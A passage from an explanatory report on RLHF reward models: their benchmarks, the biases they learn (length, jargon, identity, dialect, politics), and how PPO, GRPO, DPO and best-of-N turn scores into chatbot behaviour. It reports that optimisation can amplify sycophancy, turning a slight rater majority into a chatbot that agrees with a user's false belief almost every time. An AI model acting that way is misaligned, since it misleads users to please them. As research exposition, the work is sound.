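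Their remedy is a distributional reward model, which outputs a range of possible scores for an answer. One version gives a mean and a spread, and another gives a probability for each of several fixed scores. A wide range suggests that raters were applying different standards. For the mean-and-spread version, the answer itself explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. A developer could therefore discover that a dataset mixes standards even if nobody recorded which standard each rater used.

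A range also makes it possible to score answers cautiously. The researchers judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, so that an answer some raters would hate scored badly. The fixed-score version then preferred the harmful reply only 13% of the time, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary combined model. The reduction came from the cautious scoring, since the same distributional model preferred the harmful reply 32% of the time when answers were judged by their average score, which is worse than the ordinary model.

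Multi-attribute reward models instead score each quality separately. ArmoRM, released in 2024, predicts ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity, then combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. This makes it possible to see why an answer scored well. But someone still has to choose the weights or learn them from data, and learning them from pooled preference pairs brings back the old problem.

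Personalised reward models take the user into account, so they can give a high score to one reply for the religious user in the example and to a different reply for the secular user. They need data about each person, which most preference datasets lack. The developer also has to decide what to personalise, such as tone, and what to keep the same for everyone, such as the answer to a question about the capital of Australia.

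None of these designs has clearly improved accuracy on standard tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry version scored best on average across several tests, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. They caution that this may not hold for other models. Such tests are also a poor way to judge a method for representing disagreement, because their questions are mostly scored as if each had one best answer.

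### Judges that write before they score

A generative reward model is a language model that keeps its ordinary last layer and gives its judgement as text. It reads the prompt and one or more answers, usually writes out some reasoning, and ends with a score or a verdict such as "A". Developers can prompt an existing chatbot to do this or train a model for the purpose.

These judges spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. *E-GenRM* (2026), a paper on shopping assistants, cites two examples from ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference: RM-R1, which treats judging as a reasoning task, and PGenRM, which adapts its judgement to the user. Language models had become much better at reasoning, and a judge that writes can check a calculation before giving a verdict. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had worked well in mathematics and coding, and developers wanted a comparable signal for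 open-ended tasks, where a program can't check the answer. Developers can also change a written guideline in minutes, whereas changing a conventional reward model's preferences requires new data and retraining. DeepSeek's use of its own model as a judge in V4 fits this trend.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenRS, a system from Alibaba that uses such a judge. The judge, an unmodified Qwen model, first lists the important differences between two answers, then writes weighted criteria for that pair and compares the answers on each criterion on a scale from −2 to 2. A program calculates the weighted average. For the Sydney question, the judge might give accuracy a weight of 3 and usefulness for planning a weight of 2. If the Canberra answer wins by 2 on accuracy and loses by 1 on usefulness, the result is (3 × 2 − 2 × 1)/5 = 0.8 in its favour.

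The judge follows a general guideline for writing criteria. An expert wrote the first draft, and an automated search improved it by keeping the edits that brought the judge closer to human choices on about 2,000 pairs. This raised the judge's score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, from 85.4 to 90.7. The system therefore still contains human preferences, but as text that people can read.

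Language models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so for these tests OpenRS judged each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. This doubles the number of judgements, and judges that write out their assessments are already slow. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers would take 120 comparisons, so during training OpenRS picks one answer at random and compares the other 15 with it.

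Jia and colleagues also trained the same policy on the same prompts, once with a conventional reward model and once with OpenRS. The average score over five tests was 68.4 with the conventional model and 71.3 with OpenRS. This result favours OpenRS, but most of the gain came from one test, JudgeMark, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The OpenRS policy did slightly worse on a test of emotional understanding.

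### How researchers test reward models

The standard measure is ranking accuracy, the share of test questions on which the reward model gives its highest score to the answer known to be best. By 2025, the leading models were right well over 90% of the time on RewardBench, the first widely used test. Malik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI then built RewardBench 2, on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

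RewardBench 2 tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions people had asked chatbots. Each prompt usually has one correct and three incorrect answers, so random guessing scores 25%. Five of the benchmark's six parts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and obeying precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" above any wrong answer and close to each other.

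The table gives results that Malik and colleagues, Liu, Zeng and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues report.

| Reward model | How it judges | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRS with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model (2026) | Writes criteria for each pair | 90.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters, experimental version (2025) | Single score | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (2025) | Single score | 84.1 |
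| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Chatbot prompted to judge | 79.5 |
| QRM, 27 billion parameters (2024) | Distribution of scores | 76.7 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters (2024) | Several attributes | 66.5 |

OpenRS leads, but it uses a far larger model. When both systems use the same Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork scores 78.2 and OpenRS 75.1, although OpenRS has the higher average across four tests. Conventional models also do well on long texts. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that they mostly ranked at the top, with many powerful generative models in the middle.

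The Skywork models use the plain Bradley–Terry loss, and their advantage comes from data. The developers gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and used human raters and language models to select 26 million of them. In an earlier trial, adding 12 million unselected pairs brought no improvement. In a small experiment, human checks raised the average test score by 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and other tools.

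A high average score can hide weak spots. The model that averaged 84.1 scored 98% on staying on topic and 97% on safety, but only 66% on following precise instructions, even though a program could check many of those instructions perfectly. Most other reward models scored below 50% on that category.

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into probabilities. When a reward model gives a response an 80% chance of being preferred, it should be right about 80% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) checked this on RewardBench 2 and found that well-calibrated reward models tend to be accurate as well, but that a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

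### Whether a better test score gives a better model

Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since developers care about the finished policy. Its quality as a proxy depends on how they use the scores.

A reward model's benchmark score is a good predictor of its performance in best-of-N, where it only has to pick from existing answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked, where 1 would be a perfect match. The link may be weaker in specialised fields. For counselling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.63 for RewardBench 2 and 0.70 for its own specialised test, but the gap between the two is small, and it measured quality by similarity to a reference reply.

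In reinforcement learning, a reward model's benchmark score predicts the policy's performance much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 different reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and training it with DPO instead, on the same preference data, raised the average to 60.3. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies at about the DPO level. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models came from a different line of language models than the policy, and training with them often failed to improve it. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than use the top model itself.

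An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer an explanation. Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally, but mistakes differ in how much they affect training. If the policy almost never names Melbourne as Australia's capital, a wrong score for that answer hardly matters. Some mistakes even help. A policy can get stuck on mediocre answers it already writes often, and a reward model that scores those answers too low pushes it towards better ones. The proofs concern a simplified policy with one prompt. In experiments with real language models, measures that weighted mistakes by their likely harm usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than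 plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

A generative judge can also reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of a judge's verdicts was a weak predictor of how well the policy trained with it would perform. A score that also required sound reasoning predicted this far better, with a correlation of 0.947 on HelpSteer3 data.

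Reasoning before the verdict may not help the policy, however. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of creative writing in two forms, one that reasoned first and one that answered only "A" or "B". The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961 on a rating scale like the one used for chess players. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501.

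Those ratings came from a larger model trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with the votes on 79% of new story pairs. It was also an answer-only judge, so it may have shared some preferences with the smaller ones. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. A limited follow-up with another model as the evaluator was inconclusive.

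## What reward models reward besides quality

A reward model can pick the better answer most of the time and still give extra points for jargon, a bulleted list or a particular dialect. Researchers look for such preferences by comparing the scores of answers that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature being tested. Finding the cause takes further experiments. If two reward models trained on the same preference pairs score answers differently, the difference may come from their base models, the language models they were built from. If unrelated base models acquire the same preference from the same pairs, the pairs are the more likely source. If a reward model favours a feature more strongly than the raters did, training has amplified their preference.

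### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten leading open reward models to score replies to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every token in each model's vocabulary, including emoji and scraps of computer code. That meant about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. This method, called exhaustive token search, is certain to find each model's highest-scoring one-token answer.

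One developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama preferred "freedom". The researchers also had all ten models rank more than 7,000 things, people and ideas from a website where visitors vote on which of two items ranks higher. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. On a scale where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones, the models agreed with one another at 0.55 on average and with the website's visitors at only 0.29. The visitors are not a representative sample, but the disagreement among the models makes it hard to believe that they all measure the same human preferences.

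*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a later paper by largely the same team, tested whether love and freedom were part of a pattern. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and sorted the answers with a dictionary from psychology. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as success, ability and freedom. "Communion" words concern relationships, such as love, family and friendship. For the best thing, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The Llama models favoured agency words only relative to the Gemma models. Their ten highest-scoring answers still contained more communion words than agency words, 3.7 to 2.3 on average, compared with 5 to 0 for the Gemma models.

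The difference was there before any reward training. To compare the language models themselves, the researchers looked at how likely each was to answer with a given word. If Gemma gives the word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the word scores

½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p).

The first factor keeps words that both models are unlikely to produce from dominating the ranking, and the second is positive for words that Llama is more likely to produce than Gemma. If a word had a probability of 5% for Gemma and 60% for Llama, for example, its score would be 0.325 × 2.48, or about 0.81. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally widened with model size. The pretrained versions of the smaller models showed the same split between agency and communion before any training as assistants.

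Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and used identical data and settings for both. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, reducing the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma one did, and the gap between it and the other two did not close even with about 100,000 pairs.

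A large gap also remained between two reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text and may preserve its values too, so the gap can't be judged by the number of pairs alone. The controlled runs have a similar weakness, because they trained only a small set of added parameters, which may leave more of the base model intact than full retraining would. They were also small by commercial standards. Skywork-Reward-V2 used about 250 times as many pairs as the largest of them.

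One-word answers are also a narrow test. The team did not train a chatbot with either reward model, so the experiments don't show whether a user would notice the difference in a paragraph of advice.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Surface features are harder to isolate than single words because, in ordinary data, longer answers often do contain more information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrote that version to remove it. Adding jargon might change "healthy blood pressure" to "hemodynamic homeostasis". The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. They made 100 such pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

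Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict was the standard against which four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork collection, were compared. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. They preferred the longer version 60% of the time, while people preferred it 34% of the time. The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, and people chose it 21% of the time. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%, and lowest for lists, which the models chose almost 90% of the time and people chose about as often.

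The human judgments used as the standard were not always reliable. The published agreement rates imply that the three judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a majority verdict, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were about research on language processing.

To find where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. The labels favoured a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list, and jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. The reward models favoured such features more strongly. Across the test pairs, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models'. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the same amplification for length, where a mild imbalance in the data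 becomes a strong link between length and reward.

Part of this amplification follows from the arithmetic of the Bradley–Terry model. A 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. Between two otherwise equal answers, the one with jargon scores 0.18 higher and wins every time, although raters would choose it only slightly more than half the time. Counting wins therefore makes a small preference look large. A gap of 0.18 would seldom decide between a good answer and a bad one, but policy optimisation can still increase the reward by adding jargon to every answer.

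A reward model can also learn to reward the wrong feature. If raters chose answers for their accuracy, and accurate answers in the data tend to use technical terms, the model can learn to reward the terms. Labels that don't include the raters' reasons do little to prevent this.

### Corrections that overshoot

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* adds training pairs to break the link between having a feature and being preferred. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept that answer labelled as rejected. Further training on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature lowered average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large differences between features, and left RewardBench scores essentially unchanged.

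| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. The slight worsening for lists is expected if the method works as designed, because the response with a list is always the rejected one in the new pairs, even though people often want a list.

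Newer reward models show the same problem on a larger scale. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of similar length, and a padded correct one of about 477 words. A reward model that judges answers by correctness alone should prefer the right answer equally often whether or not it is padded. An older model preferred the right answer much more often when it was padded. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, preferred it less often when it was padded.

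Fein and colleagues corrected this without retraining. Let h be the list of numbers from which a reward model's last layer computes the score. The researchers averaged these lists for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, p, is a direction that represents padding. For any new answer, they replaced h with

h − (p · h)p,

which removes whatever part of the list lies along that direction, so that it can no longer affect the score. This narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers and did not significantly reduce accuracy on RewardBench 2. It also worked for a preference about the order in which answers appear and for the penalty on hedged wording.

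It did not work well for flattery, or for a newly found preference for or against the writing style of particular language models. Such preferences apparently don't lie along a single direction. *BiasReducer* (2026) also edits only the reward model's last layer, but first learns which features a given model is sensitive to and then chooses the edits for each new dataset. Across five reward models, it raised scores on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points.

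### Identity, dialect and stereotypes

Reward models can also favour an answer because of who seems to be speaking, which is more serious than a preference for lists. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on advice from Reddit forums, using readers' upvotes as labels. They then put "I am a woman.", "I am a man." or nothing in front of identical answers. On the legal advice forum, a model built on Llama 2 preferred the answer starting "I am a woman." to the one with no prefix 98.8% of the time, and to the one starting "I am a man." about 90% of the time.

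A tiny score gap could again produce such lopsided rates, so the researchers also added the phrases to answers of different quality. The model normally picked the better legal answer 79% of the time. When the worse answer began with "I am a woman." and the better one had no prefix, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. With "I am black." it fell by 15. The preference sometimes outweighed real differences in quality.

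Kumar and colleagues traced it to the training data. The base models started with different preferences among the phrases, but after training on the Reddit votes they all tended to favour "woman" and "black". Models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data instead generally preferred answers with no gender prefix and favoured "white" over "black". The experiment doesn't show what in the votes or labels produced either pattern. The cue was also artificial, since few answers open this way, and the base models are now several years old.

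The two experiments differed in how closely the test questions resembled the training data, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that base models have a lasting effect. Apart from the added phrase, the Reddit models judged the kind of answers they had trained on. Preference pairs contain little about the greatest thing ever in one word, so the data may leave the base model's leanings on that question uncorrected.

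Developers can reduce the effect of the phrases with a simple change to the training data. Kumar and colleagues added three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen phrases and kept the original label, which teaches the model that the phrases don't matter. This substantially reduced the phrases' effect on accuracy, with little loss of overall performance. Training with phrases about gender also reduced the effect of phrases about race, and vice versa.

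Token search also showed that reward models can give low scores to the names of social groups. Visitors to the voting website ranked "Black people" around 200th among the 7,000 or more entries, while the reward models ranked the phrase around 6,600th on average. In a search for very short answers, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring replies to both the question about the greatest thing and the question about the worst. A model that only associated the word with something bad should have scored it higher for the second question. Christian and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training for harmlessness is responsible. If a group appears mostly in offensive answers that raters rejected, the reward model can learn to penalise the mention as well as the offence. The raters' judgments would then be correct, and the error would come from what the model learned from them.

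Reward models can also treat people differently based on dialect, even when the text doesn't mention a group. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated 1,843 test prompts and their answers from mainstream American English into African American Language, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. All 17 reward models they tested became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, the reward model preferred a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred the answer that gave the PIN when the request was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

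The models also scored mainstream versions of the same answers higher, even when the prompt was in African American Language. This is less clearly a fault, because Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that didn't. The translations came from fixed rules, and speakers rated text from one set of rules only moderately natural, so awkward wording may explain part of the lower scores. On 2,365 pairs with text that people wrote themselves, mostly tweets, slightly more models favoured African American Language than mainstream English. Those texts had no prompt, which is unusual for a reward model's input.

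The loss of accuracy is the stronger evidence, because the right choice should be the same in both versions. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets they examined and think this may be part of the cause. More careful raters would not fix the problem if they still saw almost no examples of the dialect.

A wider audit, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), suggests that better reward models won't necessarily be fairer. It tested 27 models, mostly reward models, for social bias and examined five leading ones closely. When a sentence could continue with or against a stereotype, the leading models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but to prefer those about gender and occupation. Because these tendencies cancel out, a model's average bias can be near zero even though it is not neutral on any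 of these subjects. Among the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, higher scores were correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) and religious ones (0.52), but not gender stereotypes (−0.37).

The wording of a test can also greatly affect its results. In one test of everyday moral judgement, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that a 70-billion-parameter reward model chose the acceptable action 39% of the time with a generic prompt and 99.6% of the time when the prompt made the task explicit. Audits that score short texts with little or no context may therefore produce different results when the prompt is more explicit.

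### Political slant

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length. Three public reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the difference was greater for larger models.

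To test whether raters' own politics explained the reward models' preference for left-leaning statements, the researchers trained new reward models on facts and falsehoods instead of human preferences. They used four datasets, including science questions and statements drawn from Wikipedia, removed the small amount of political content they found, and trained models of three sizes on each. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the models still favoured the left-leaning statements.

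The slant varied by subject. Both the public models and the new ones preferred left-leaning statements on renewable energy and labour unions, but right-leaning ones on taxation. Fulay and colleagues also checked whether the slant came only from wording, which could happen if words like "not" were common in both false statements and right-leaning ones. A simple model given only short runs of words reproduced the slant on one of the four datasets, a set of basic facts written by language models, but showed no clear relationship to it on the other three.

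So a reward model can lean left without learning from raters' opinions, though those opinions may still contribute when it learns from preferences. The base model is an obvious possible source of the lean, given how long its leanings about love and freedom can last. But the experiment can't confirm this, because all 12 combinations started from the Pythia family of language models, which all learned from the same text. Training unrelated base models on the same facts, as in the experiments with Llama and Gemma, would be a more direct test.

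## Policy optimisation: how the score changes the outputs

Users notice what a reward model scores highly only after policy optimisation has trained the chatbot to produce it. This training can turn a slight preference among raters into something the chatbot does almost every time.

### Reward minus a penalty

For a prompt x and an answer y, let r(x, y) be the reward model's score, π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives that answer, and π_ref(y | x) its probability under the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

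maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average covers the training prompts and the answers the policy writes to them. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. For one prompt it is

KL = Σ π(y | x) × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

summed over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model seldom gives. The weight β sets the price of moving. Besides keeping the policy near answers the reward model can judge, the penalty is meant to stop it from settling on a single high-scoring answer.

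If the developer could set every probability freely, the best choice would be

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β means little without the scale of the scores.

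Papers define β differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) puts 1/β in front of the KL term, so its β of 10 corresponds to a β of 0.1 in the formulas above.

### From a 60% majority to 96% of answers

Suppose the reference model agrees with the user that Sydney is the capital in 30% of its answers and names Canberra in the other 70%. Six in ten raters preferred the agreeable answer, so its score is 0.405 higher. Assume that all answers of the same kind have the same score. The odds of an agreeable answer start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and the ideal solution multiplies them by exp(0.405/β).

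| β | Odds multiplied by | Answers that go along with Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 96% |

With β = 1, the multiplier equals the raters' odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. An evenly split reference model would then agree in 60% of its answers, matching the raters. In general the multiplier is 1.5 to the power 1/β, so it grows as β shrinks and reaches 58 at β = 0.1. At that setting only one user in 25 would get the correction, although four raters in ten preferred it.

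Going from 30% to 96% raises the average reward by 0.27 and produces a KL divergence of about 1. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.1, well below the gain, so the move increases the objective. At β = 1 the penalty would be about 1, and the objective would be higher if the policy stayed near its starting point.

Values of β this low are common. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used 0.05 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, and at that value the same gap would produce agreement more than 99.9% of the time. Real training runs usually stop short of the ideal solution, and real answers differ in more than one respect, so the calculation shows the direction in which training pushes a model but does not predict how often a particular chatbot will agree.

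### PPO: small steps on the policy's own answers

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this sum as intractable. Developers instead approach the solution through many small updates. The algorithm behind InstructGPT and many early chatbots is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). One round has four steps:

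1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty, which it works out token by token.
3. Another network, the value function, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the amount by which the actual result beats that prediction.
4. The program makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit.

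To apply the limit, the program divides each token's current probability by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. If R is this ratio, A the advantage and ε a small number, the quantity to maximise is

min(R × A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had a probability of 0.30. If its advantage is positive, training pushes the probability up until it reaches 0.36. Beyond that point the expression no longer rises, so the token has no further effect until the next batch. If its advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.24. The limit doesn't block corrections: if other updates had lowered a good token to 0.20, training would still raise it. According to Lambert, developers commonly take one to four update steps on a batch before sampling new answers.

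Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves in total. If the penalty is weak, small changes over many rounds can still add up to a large one.

PPO takes a lot of compute because the developer has to run the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function, and generate new text throughout training.

### GRPO: answers graded against one another

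Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics, does away with the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average takes the place of the prediction. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The clipped update is the same as in PPO. Developers who keep the KL penalty usually add it directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

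Suppose one of four answers agrees about Sydney and scores 1.405, while the other three name Canberra and score 1. The mean is 1.10 and the standard deviation 0.175, so the agreeable answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the raters had been nearly unanimous and the lead ten times larger, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the information about how strong the raters' preference was. In practice, answers also differ in length, tone and detail, which adds to the spread of scores, so a larger lead does count for more than a small one. Lambert describes a related distortion that gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

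GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the best answer in a group happened to use a bulleted list, the update reinforces the list along with whatever made the answer good. Over many prompts, these effects should cancel out unless the reward model gives higher scores to lists.

### DPO: the same target without a reward model

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues took the ideal solution and solved it for the reward:

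r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the one nobody can compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels. With the policy being trained in place of π*, the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer is

d = β × [ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))],

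and the loss for one preference pair is ln(1 + exp(−d)). This is the reward model's loss with d in place of the score gap. In effect, an answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much more likely it has become since training began.

Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. As in reward model training, badly predicted pairs have a larger effect on the update. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

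A small majority in the labels can become near-uniform behaviour even without a reward model. If 60% of the labels favour agreeing about Sydney, the loss is lowest when d = 0.405. At β = 0.1, the expression in brackets must then equal 4.05. A policy that started out agreeing 30% of the time reaches that value when it agrees 96% of the time, as in the table.

DPO and PPO can treat answers outside the data differently. The DPO loss depends only on how the two answers in a pair have changed relative to each other, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls by a larger proportion. Other answers then gain the lost probability. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, and the only preference pair favours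 the first over the second. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time, the third 90% of the time and the second never minimises the DPO loss, although no rater has judged the third answer. The KL-regularised objective rules this policy out because its optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor based on the reward, and the third answer's reference probability is zero.

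The example is extreme, since real language models give almost every text some probability, but the problem also occurs in practice. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained models to adjust sound settings on request, using values of β from 0 to 1. DPO often lost the required output format at low β, while GRPO kept it in 100% of answers even at β = 0. The comparison somewhat favours GRPO, because GRPO's reward explicitly penalised breaking the format.

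### Best-of-N: selection without training

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged. The reference model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 10. If every agreeable answer scores above every correction, the user gets a correction only when all N answers are corrections. If the reference model writes an agreeable answer 30% of the time, the user gets one 76% of the time for N = 4 and 99.7% of the time for N = 16.

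Generating 16 answers to show one costs too much for most products. Developers can instead fine-tune the model on the answers that the reward model scores highest, a method called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful implementations have generated 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, and that both Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2 Chat used the method.

### What the comparisons found

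Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A year later, Xu and colleagues found that PPO did better in every test they ran, from dialogue to competitive programming. They attributed its success to details such as large batches, normalised advantages and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect how much effort each team put into tuning PPO.

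Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the most informative comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Starting from the same 13-billion-parameter model, they trained with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets. PPO had the higher average score every time, but by only 0.7 points overall.

| Skill | PPO's lead over DPO (points) |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
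| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's coding gain over DPO appeared on all five datasets. Its safety gain came entirely from one dataset, which consists of votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website. PPO scored 79.4 on safety with that dataset and DPO scored 67.3, while their safety scores were within a point of each other on the other four. PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of PPO's lead in reasoning.

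The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. With DPO alone, training on 14 different preference datasets produced average scores from 51.5 to 61.0. The model averaged 56.8 before preference training, so some datasets made it worse. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's score on school mathematics from 53 to 58, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

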